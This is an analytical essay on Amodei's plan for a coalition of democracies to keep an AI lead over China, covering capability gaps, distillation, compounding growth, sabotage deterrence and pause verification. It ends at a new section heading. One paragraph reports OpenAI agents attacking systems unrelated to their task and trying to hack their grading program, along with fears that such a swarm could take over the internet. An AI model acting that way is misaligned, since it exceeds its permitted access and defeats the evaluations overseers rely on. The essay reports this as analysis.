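At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said on stage with Amodei that a somewhat slower pace would be better, so that society could get the transition right, but that this would take coordination. He also wanted at least minimum international safety standards. Amodei agreed that he would like more time but thought geopolitical rivals made slowing down difficult. If the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out.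 An agreement among a few American-based companies would be far easier to reach than one among states, but it would work only while chip controls kept everyone else too far behind to compete.

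## Whether a lead in AI lasts and turns into national power

Amodei's coalition needs a lead that is large, that lasts until outsiders accept its terms, and that turns into military and economic strength. If any of these conditions fails, the world will stay bipolar or multipolar whatever the coalition intends. Rivals a few months behind may have all the AI they need to defend themselves, and those who expect to catch up soon have little reason to make concessions. A better model also poses little threat if the country that owns it takes ten years to put it to use.

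### How far behind Chinese models are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of capability. On this index, American companies have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), estimated a similar lag by another method. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI's method assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model succeeds at the task with probability σ(θ − δ). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI then estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or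 standard sets of test tasks.

On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as good. If DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance. But if DeepSeek V4's chance were already 95%, GPT-5.5's could be only about five percentage points higher.

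Gaps given in percentages can therefore look small because the tests are easy. Several such figures appeared in 2026:

- The gap was 2.7% in Stanford's AI Index, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).
- Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)).
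- The Chinese state newspaper's figure for October was around 3% (China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026)).

In CAISI's results, the gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78% respectively.

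On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more reliable, even though CAISI is part of the American government and so not neutral, because it fixed its list of benchmarks in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on.

The release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot on 16 July 2026 briefly suggested that the gap had closed. In one popular ranking it beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that a lead of six to 12 months might have disappeared. A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models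 reached step 28.5. When asked to write working attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the best American models.

Kimi K3's performance was also uneven outside hacking. It came first in a ranking of how well models build web pages, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, where some American models solved close to 90% (The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*). So the size of the gap depends on what a country wants AI for.

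*Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported the British institute's wider estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. By late November the outlook for China had worsened again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months and pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

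Most of these estimates are between four and nine months, less than the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's good scenario. They cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies hold some models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says Chinese companies have also begun to keep their best models to themselves, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

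### Chips, rented servers and copied answers

Chinese developers have stayed this close with much less computing power. In one year, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. If compute alone determined the gap, it should be longer than a few months.

China's own factories make too few chips to explain the result. McGuire estimates that Huawei's output is a few per cent of Nvidia's, and Anthropic adds that China cannot make large quantities of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Smugglers supply some of the other chips. At the price implied by Amodei's figures for DeepSeek, the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case would buy about 125,000 chips, far fewer than the millions he thought powerful AI would need. But prosecutors can count only the smuggling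 they discover. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia are even harder to count, because they never enter China.

The other explanation is distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In an earlier memo, the White House had made a similar charge, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*).

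Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and published its findings in November (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). In one example of the method, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. They paid for each difficult answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked.

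An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two other people Reuters interviewed, both familiar with Chinese developers' work, called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave figures. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how good Chinese models would be without it.

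How long a lead could last depends partly on the answer. A company that learns mainly from a rival's answers will find it hard to overtake that rival, because it needs the rival to solve a problem first. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. But such a company is also hard to outpace, since each new American model gives it more to copy. If Washington is right, blocking distillation could lengthen the lead considerably, but if the other two people are right, Chinese companies would lose some ground and then keep improving.

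### What a lag of six months is worth

How much a months-long lag matters depends on how fast the technology is improving. The evaluator METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours.

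If a rival follows the same curve later, the leader's time horizon is longer by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by 3.6:

| Rival's lag | Factor | Rival's time horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 3 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | about 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | about 100 | 16 minutes |

A rival can therefore be fewer months behind but further behind in capability. If time horizons double every seven months, the leader's time horizon is 2.2 times that of a rival eight months behind. If they double every 3.6 months, it is 3.2 times that of a rival six months behind. The blogger thezvi, whose median guess in *On Kimi K3* put the model six months behind, similarly wrote that "the months are denser now".

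Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. It puts the average rate of progress since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier must therefore have risen faster than that recently, or in jumps.

But a model that can handle tasks ten times as long does not make a country ten times as powerful. A person can split a long task into shorter ones for a weaker model, though this takes more time and leads to more mistakes. A country with more chips can also run more copies of a model, which a time horizon does not measure. For this reason, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) considered total computing capacity a better guide to America's advantage than benchmark scores. It also predicted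 that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025, which they did not do on Epoch AI's index, but the argument about capacity does not depend on that forecast.

Many uses also require a minimum level of capability, so the same lag can be nearly irrelevant for one military purpose and decisive for another. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most capable American models managed six and seven. An attacker who can try many times may need only the weaker model, at least against a small, poorly defended network like the one in the test. But Kimi K3 wasn't capable enough for the attacks on Chrome and had no success there.

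Armies may not need a frontier model for much of what they do. A drone that has to recognise a vehicle, for example, gains little from a model that can work alone for 27 hours. Researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army widely use distillation to make small, specialised models that run on local machines, according to a Reuters review carried by MyJoyOnline.

### How a lead could compound

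On METR's curve, a rival that stays a fixed amount of time behind the leader also stays behind by a constant factor. That factor grows only if the lag lengthens or the curve steepens. Recursive self-improvement could cause both if, as Anthropic argues, an advantage in chips and models compounds.

Tom Davidson (2025) applied similar reasoning to whole economies. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* explored how the leading country might come to produce more than 99% of the world's output through superexponential growth, in which the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Today a richer country cannot quickly turn its wealth into more workers, because people take about twenty years to raise and educate. If AI systems and robots did the work, it could build more workers right away, and some of them could do research that made the rest more productive.

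A simplified example shows how this affects a lead. Suppose a country's growth rate is proportional to its output Y, so that dY/dt = kY². If its output starts at Y₀, it reaches Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after t years. The leader starts with an output of 2 and a growth rate of 4%, and its rival starts with an output of 1 and a growth rate of 2%, so k is 0.02.

| Years | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Rival's output | Leader's share |
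|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4% | 1 | 67% |
| 15 | 5 | 10% | 1.4 | 78% |
| 20 | 10 | 20% | 1.7 | 86% |
| 24 | 50 | 100% | 1.9 | 96% |
| 24.75 | 200 | 400% | 2.0 | 99% |

If both countries had grown at a steady 3%, the leader would have kept its 67% share. With accelerating growth, an ordinary difference in size becomes overwhelming. Davidson presents this as a way for the leader to gain, without attacking anyone, what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough for complete world domination (Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025)).

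The equation makes the leader's output infinite after 25 years, which is impossible. Growth would slow at some point for lack of energy, materials or land, and the leader's final share depends on when that happens. The equation also assumes that each country grows only by its own efforts. China grew faster than the much larger American economy for decades, partly because it could buy machines and learn methods that others had developed. If a rival can do the same with AI, its growth rate will depend on the leader's technology as well as its own, and the gap may stop widening.

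Davidson accounts for trade and the spread of technology and still thinks such dominance is possible, though he describes the essay as speculative and tentative. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argued that technology would spread much less once AI systems did the research, because few people would know the important secrets and a company staffed by AI would have no place for a human spy. The commenter thought even a small country could outgrow the rest if it had a sizeable head start ("Years definitely, months maybe") and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The measured gap is in months, which the commenter thought might be enough.

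Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, complicates the argument about secrecy. A company can keep its research methods secret, but customers who buy access to a model see its answers, and rivals can learn from them. To prevent this, the company would have to keep its best models off the market and give up income that pays for the next ones.

### Ding's case for slow diffusion

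Jeffrey Ding doubts that even a large lead in AI models would soon become national power. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, change many parts of an economy, but Ding studied how more than ten earlier ones spread and found that this takes decades. In his ChinAI reply to Anthropic's paper on 2028, he gives the example of electricity's effect on armies, which came gradually and mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons.

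Anthropic wrote that a government could put a new AI capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Its evidence was the war in Ukraine, where armies have shortened the cycle of developing and testing weapons to weeks. Ding replies that people have exaggerated how much AI the drones used there rely on, and that many problems must be solved before AI drones can operate in large numbers.

He also disputes Amodei's claim that China would gain more than the United States if their models were equally capable. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the rate of American ones, although China has large cloud companies of its own. He thinks the American armed forces probably lead the world in using private technology companies to adopt AI. On this evidence, the United States would still be ahead if the two countries had equally capable models.

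Cloud computing is a reasonable guide to how offices will adopt AI, but perhaps not to how factories will. The Next Web, citing Stanford's index, reported that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, describes a Chinese strategy of deploying AI rapidly across the economy instead of relying on a single breakthrough model. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, also expected diffusion to decide who benefits most from AI, but could not tell which country was ahead. China led in patents in many industries. Ding's claim about weak adoption is therefore less well supported than his claim about slow adoption.

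His third complaint is about deadlines. He says that people have been telling him AGI is two years away since he started working on AI governance in 2017. This is a good reason to distrust a specific date, but a forecast that is a year or two early can still be right about what is coming. Nor does it show that progress is slow. METR's time horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, though on a newer set of tasks.

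If AI takes more than a decade to affect national power, export controls look worse, because they give China a reason to build a chip industry that no foreign government could restrict. Slow diffusion would weaken the case for both Amodei's plan and his fears, since a one-year lead would be no more decisive for China than for the United States.

The strongest objection to Ding is that AI, unlike electric motors and other earlier technologies, might help to install itself by writing the software, training the staff and reorganising the work. Ding concedes that self-improving AI could be different, but cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to switch from writing code to designing the AI's environment and monitoring it. He thinks a whole economy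 or army would need far longer to make such changes. A reader commented on his essay that he had dismissed recursive self-improvement too quickly.

The experiment supports the reader's view about as well as it supports Ding's. Three people did reorganise their work, and they produced a finished product. AI should also spread fastest in software, as with Mythos Preview and Firefox, because nobody has to build anything physical. A navy that wants ten thousand autonomous boats needs shipyards, engines and maintenance crews, and better models can speed up only some of that. A lead of several months might therefore matter for cyberattacks but hardly at all for a naval war.

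### What would decide between them

Some of the evidence should come soon. On 16 November 2026, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and American companies are trying to stop distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. If Chinese models fall from about seven months behind to more than 12, then access to American chips and to American models' answers was probably keeping them close. If the lag doesn't change, Chinese developers are better at working with little compute than Anthropic assumes.

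tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, propose a harder test, which is to ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. If the second kind matters more, Chinese progress should slow when American progress does, and the coalition could spend its lead on safety without losing much of it. If the first kind matters more, each month of caution would cost about a month of lead.

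Comparing companies that have similar access to one another's published work but very different amounts of compute would test whether a lead compounds. If it does, the companies with the most chips should pull away once AI does most of the research, and the lag should grow from one generation of models to the next even if export rules stay the same. Epoch AI has put the lag at four to 14 months since 2023, with no such trend so far, but AI did little of the research for most of that period.

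Whether a lead in AI turns into national power depends on when the technology is put to use. Useful records would show how many months pass between a model's first success at a task and its routine use by an air force, a hospital system or a car factory, and whether that interval is getting shorter. If the interval stays at several years while models improve every few months, Ding is right about diffusion even if he is wrong about the speed of research.

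National output would be the most convincing evidence for Davidson's argument, but it would come late. In the example above, the leader's growth takes 15 years to rise from 4% to 10%, which a government could mistake for an ordinary boom. It then reaches 400% in less than ten more years.

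## Whether rival states would accept the bargain

Amodei's strategy ends peacefully only if the last countries outside the coalition decide they would be better off joining, even though they would not lead it. He expects the coalition's growing lead and benefits to persuade them. But a rival's leaders could instead sabotage the coalition's AI projects or keep trying to catch up. A lead large enough to make them stop competing may also frighten them into attacking.

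Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival's leaders score catching up at 100 and falling behind for good at 0. Joining scores 60 if the coalition keeps its promises and 0 if it breaks them, because by then the rival has stopped competing and cannot easily start again. Sabotage is equally likely to restore a level race, which scores 80, or start a war, which scores −50, so its average score is 15.

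| What the rival's leaders believe | Join | Keep competing | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coalition is 90% likely to keep its promises, and they are 30% likely to catch up | **54** | 30 | 15 |
| The same, but the coalition is only 40% likely to keep its promises | 24 | **30** | 15 |
| The coalition is 90% likely to keep its promises, but lost independence cuts the value of a kept bargain to 30 | 27 | **30** | 15 |
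| Both doubts, and only a 5% chance of catching up | 12 | 5 | **15** |

Rival leaders who trust the coalition join it, as Amodei hopes. Those who doubt that the benefits will keep coming, or who expect to lose their independence for good, keep competing. Export controls lower a rival state's chance of catching up, which strengthens the case for joining if its leaders trust the coalition but makes sabotage their best choice if they have both concerns. Pressure therefore works as Amodei intends only if the offer is credible.

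### Why the offer is hard to believe

Once a rival has stopped competing, the coalition has less reason to keep sharing benefits with it. If the rival's leaders see even a 5% chance each year that the coalition will cut off the benefits, they would put the chance of still receiving them after 20 years at only 36%.

The coalition could reassure rival states by giving them things it cannot take back, such as chips or model parameters, but O'Keefe warned that a country could then leave and keep them. If the coalition offers only access to models in its own data centres, the rival's leaders know that it can cut off that access.

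Foreign users of American AI can lose access quickly, as they did in June 2026. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui report that the day after Amodei published his plan for the coalition, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone, including customers in allied countries, until 1 July. A government that had given up its own AI programme in exchange for American models would have had no substitute when they were turned off.

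The fear of losing independence also has some basis in Amodei's writing, because he wants to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside. Yao and Guo add that his proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons applies only to their use at home. He thinks there is a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the safeguards protect Americans and the weapons are for use against countries like China.

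### What Atoms for Peace achieved

Atoms for Peace, Amodei's model for the offer, had a mixed record. In 1953, Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 but never held the large stockpile he had described. Most of the help went directly from one government to another. The United States signed agreements with dozens of countries and supplied research reactors, fuel and training.

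Turkey, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and Japan were among the countries that accepted, and none had nuclear weapons to give up. The Soviet Union, the main rival, helped found the agency and started its own programme of nuclear aid, but it kept building weapons. So did the United States, whose stockpile grew from just over 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. Atoms for Peace is therefore not an example of the last step in Amodei's strategy, in which the main adversary stops competing in return for benefits.

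Some recipients also built weapons. India promised to use a Canadian reactor and American heavy water for peaceful purposes, then used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. Israel accepted a small American reactor under inspection while it developed weapons with a larger one from France. Pakistan and South Africa received reactors and training, and later built bombs mainly by other means.

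Most countries that received help through Atoms for Peace never built nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to Atoms for Peace, because the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and American promises to defend allies also discouraged countries from building weapons.

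The coalition could share AI more safely than the United States shared reactors, because countries can use a model over the internet without ever holding the model itself. A country that receives a reactor can keep it and divert its fuel.

### China's terms

The Chinese government has proposed a different arrangement. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposes exclusive groups based on ideology, and it opposes using technological monopolies to disrupt the AI supply chain. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies.

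Like Amodei, Chinese officials promise to share AI's benefits with poorer countries. But they reject political conditions, including the one Amodei considers essential, that members not use AI to repress their own people. Their proposed equal right to AI, regardless of social system, would protect governments that use it for surveillance. China would also have a leading role in an organisation based in Shanghai, so its proposal is no more neutral than Amodei's.

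Beijing responded to Amodei more directly in September 2026, after he published an essay on slowing AI development in which he also asked Washington to keep chips from China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called the essay more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". Stan noted that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

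The state-run *Global Times* also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile. He pointed out that Amodei accepts that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

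Xiang identifies a real difficulty. Amodei could answer that pressure gives China a reason to negotiate, as it sometimes has in arms control. But the commerce ministry's response suggests that officials paid more attention to the threat than to the offer, and in the table above, leaders who distrust the coalition do not join.

Chinese developers have been more open about their weaknesses. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He also said that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that China could not remain a follower forever. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years.

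If China's leaders agreed with Lin and put their chance of catching up at only 20%, continued competition would be worth 20 in the table instead of 30. Neither doubt alone would then keep them out of the coalition, though both together still would. But Lin was talking about overtaking the leading developers. A government might feel secure with models a few months behind the best, and by that standard China's chances are much better. Liang's remarks also suggest that Chinese developers want more than the coalition's main offer, which is access to the products of American research.

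### The threat of sabotage

A rival that will not join and cannot keep up might attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat already limits how far any country can go. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

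They reason that a country close to superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival, because it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps gain a "strategic monopoly" strong enough to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait.

Rival states could start with espionage, then secretly corrupt the training of a model, perhaps with an insider's help. If that failed, they could openly attack the data centre's cooling system or power supply over the internet, and they might eventually use missiles. Defence would be difficult, because building a large data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and a project on the scale needed could cost several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs would also have years to interfere with construction.

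Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this standoff safer by agreeing on what would provoke each kind of attack, placing data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, since countries that want the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to accept inspections to avoid attack. Their plan, which they call the Multipolar Strategy, would block the last stage of Amodei's, because they expect rivals to disable the AI projects of a coalition close to military superiority.

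The LessWrong essay *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, meaning a state in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. Without one, the threat of sabotage would not settle into a stable standoff and would make miscalculation more likely. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM against its critics and describes a world in which no superpower stays passive while a rival makes its AI lead insurmountable. If that is correct, governments need to manage the danger of sabotage whether or not the threat produces a stable balance.

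States would find it especially hard to agree on what should trigger an attack. A nuclear strike on a city is obvious, but a company might reach recursive self-improvement gradually, in the same data centres that serve its ordinary customers. A rival that waited for clear evidence could act too late, but attacking on a rumour could start a war over a system that posed no threat.

The historical evidence on whether states attack or sabotage rivals to stop them gaining power is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, even though both targets were about to become far more dangerous. The clearest cases of sabotage, such as the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities,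 involve weaker targets. Chinese companies have so far answered American export controls by smuggling and renting chips, copying models' answers and trying to make better chips of their own. This is competition rather than sabotage, but perhaps only because nobody in Beijing thinks an American monopoly is close.

China would also have an option outside the AI industry. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war.

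### A race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark thinks the coalition would be a mistake even if nobody attacked it. In *The Hopium Wars*, published in the same month as Amodei's 2024 essay, he argued as follows:

1. To gain a lead, the coalition has to build larger models as fast as it can, which means racing to build AGI.
2. If the West races, China will almost certainly race too.
3. Both sides will then cut corners on safety.
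4. Developers will probably find out how to build AGI before they find out how to control it.
5. An AGI that nobody controls is a disaster for everyone, including the country that built it.

The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively as soon as either one builds it. If he is right, neither the coalition nor its rival has a good reason to race, and the rival has no good reason to join the coalition.

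The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Tegmark noted that forecasts of the time until AGI had shortened from decades to years, while research on controlling it had progressed more slowly than many researchers expected. Much of that research trained models not to say harmful things, which he distinguished from making them not want to do harmful things. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

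Later events support part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. The incident shows that developers cannot reliably control the agents they already have, though they may still be able to control AGI, particularly if they take longer to build it.

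A country might still rationally race if loss of control is only a risk and not close to certain. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build. One commenter on Tegmark's essay suspected that Amodei thinks roughly this way and considers permanent authoritarian rule much more likely than an AI catastrophe.

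In this example, an agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would make restraint the better choice for the United States. Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is possible because neither country wants to race for its own sake. They use a game with these payoffs:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **A country that holds back gets** | 10 | 0 |
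| **A country that races gets** | 2 | 1 |

In game theory this is a trust dilemma. Each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would prefer to race whatever the other did, so neither could rely on the other's promise to hold back.

If a country in this game thinks the other will hold back with probability c, holding back is worth 10c on average and racing is worth 2c + (1 − c). Holding back is better whenever c is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

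Whether a country would accept the bargain depends heavily on what it expects to gain by racing alone. If that gain is worth 9 instead of 2, the country needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will cooperate. If it is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. Amodei hopes that a lead could bring an "eternal 1991", so he probably values racing alone at much more than 2.

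Katzke and Futerman give three reasons for the low figure. A country close to superintelligence invites an attack, it may lose control of what it builds, and the few people in charge of the system might overthrow the country's democracy. They argue that these dangers follow from the same assumption that makes people want to race, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. A system can surpass every army and every other AI only if it improves extremely fast, and fast improvement also makes it hardest to control.

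Katzke and Futerman also argue that a country can avoid an attack only if its rivals don't know how important superintelligence is, don't know how close the country has come, or expect to win themselves. If the rivals don't know how important it is, there is no race. Hiding the project would be very hard, since spies and satellites can observe its data centres, power supply and staff. If the rivals expect to win, the race is so close that nobody has time for safety. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

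This argument is strongest against a secret national project to build superintelligence, like the Manhattan Project. It is weaker against Amodei's coalition, which seeks an advantage in AI more generally. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can try to stay ahead in technology without racing to superintelligence. That distinction has become less clear, however, since they wrote in December 2024. They thought inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, but OpenAI now plans to build an automated AI researcher as part of its normal business.

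*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Tegmark's alternative depends on self-interest too. He would let countries go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Each government would ban AGI until developers could give numerical safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines have to. The United States and China would do this separately, for their own protection, and then press all other countries to follow. Neither would have to trust the other at the start, but the leaders of both would have to believe Tegmark's fourth premise.

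### Whether a pause would hold

Amodei long doubted that rival states would accept the bargain. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that stopping AI or slowing it substantially was not realistic. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that someone will follow it wherever there is enough data and computing power. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the technology is too valuable to them and nobody could force them to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that voluntary pauses would work, because the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, are the ones that armies want, and without inspections each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

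By September 2026, Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down, though not about China. He cited the recent incidents and the speed at which AI was helping to build its successors. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but that now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

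Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He says the steps need not come strictly in this order, but he still wants to slow AI progress in democracies without giving up the American lead.

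In December, Amodei said he would support only a verifiable global pause that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that he doubted such an agreement would last. He preferred other ways to slow AI worldwide, including national regulation, chip controls and limits on distillation. China has no say in most of these measures, and some are aimed at China.

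Amodei's case for export controls partly undermines his doubts about enforcement. He believes that powerful AI takes millions of chips, and that nobody could easily smuggle that many. If he is right, inspectors should also be able to find the data centres that hold them. The method for building powerful AI may be simple, but very few countries can get the chips it requires.

However, inspections would get harder over time because training keeps getting cheaper. Amodei estimates that the cost falls by a factor of about four a year. At that rate, a country with a fixed chip allowance under the treaty could do 64 times as much with its chips after three years. The limit would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects. A treaty might therefore gain the year or two that Amodei wants but be very difficult to maintain for twenty years.

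Any inspections would also have to take place in countries outside the coalition. Ryan (2026) makes this his main objection to Amodei's June plan in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute. An AI-designed disease or an uncontrolled AI system would not stop at the coalition's borders, so someone has to be able to see what non-members are doing. Ryan also thinks countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. In Amodei's plan, developing countries appear only as recipients of benefits, although many of them are especially exposed because their health systems and computer defences are weaker.

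Ryan contrasts this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends. The comparison supports him more on verification than on legitimacy. The treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons but barred its other members from acquiring them, and India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it. Most other countries accepted this unequal bargain, which is mildly encouraging for Amodei. But they helped negotiate it, and the Soviet Union helped lead the talks.

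Ryan would start with a process in the UN General Assembly on how to verify limits on frontier AI, and would give the countries most at risk a central role in setting standards. Eventually, a body with broader membership than any one coalition would be able to restrict the most dangerous systems. He concedes that verification has always been difficult for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and takes this as a reason to begin early. He cites the attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, which failed in 2001 after a decade of work. The United States rejected the draft agreement, so both it and China would have to be persuaded to let inspectors in.

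## Whether the coalition would hold together and stay democratic

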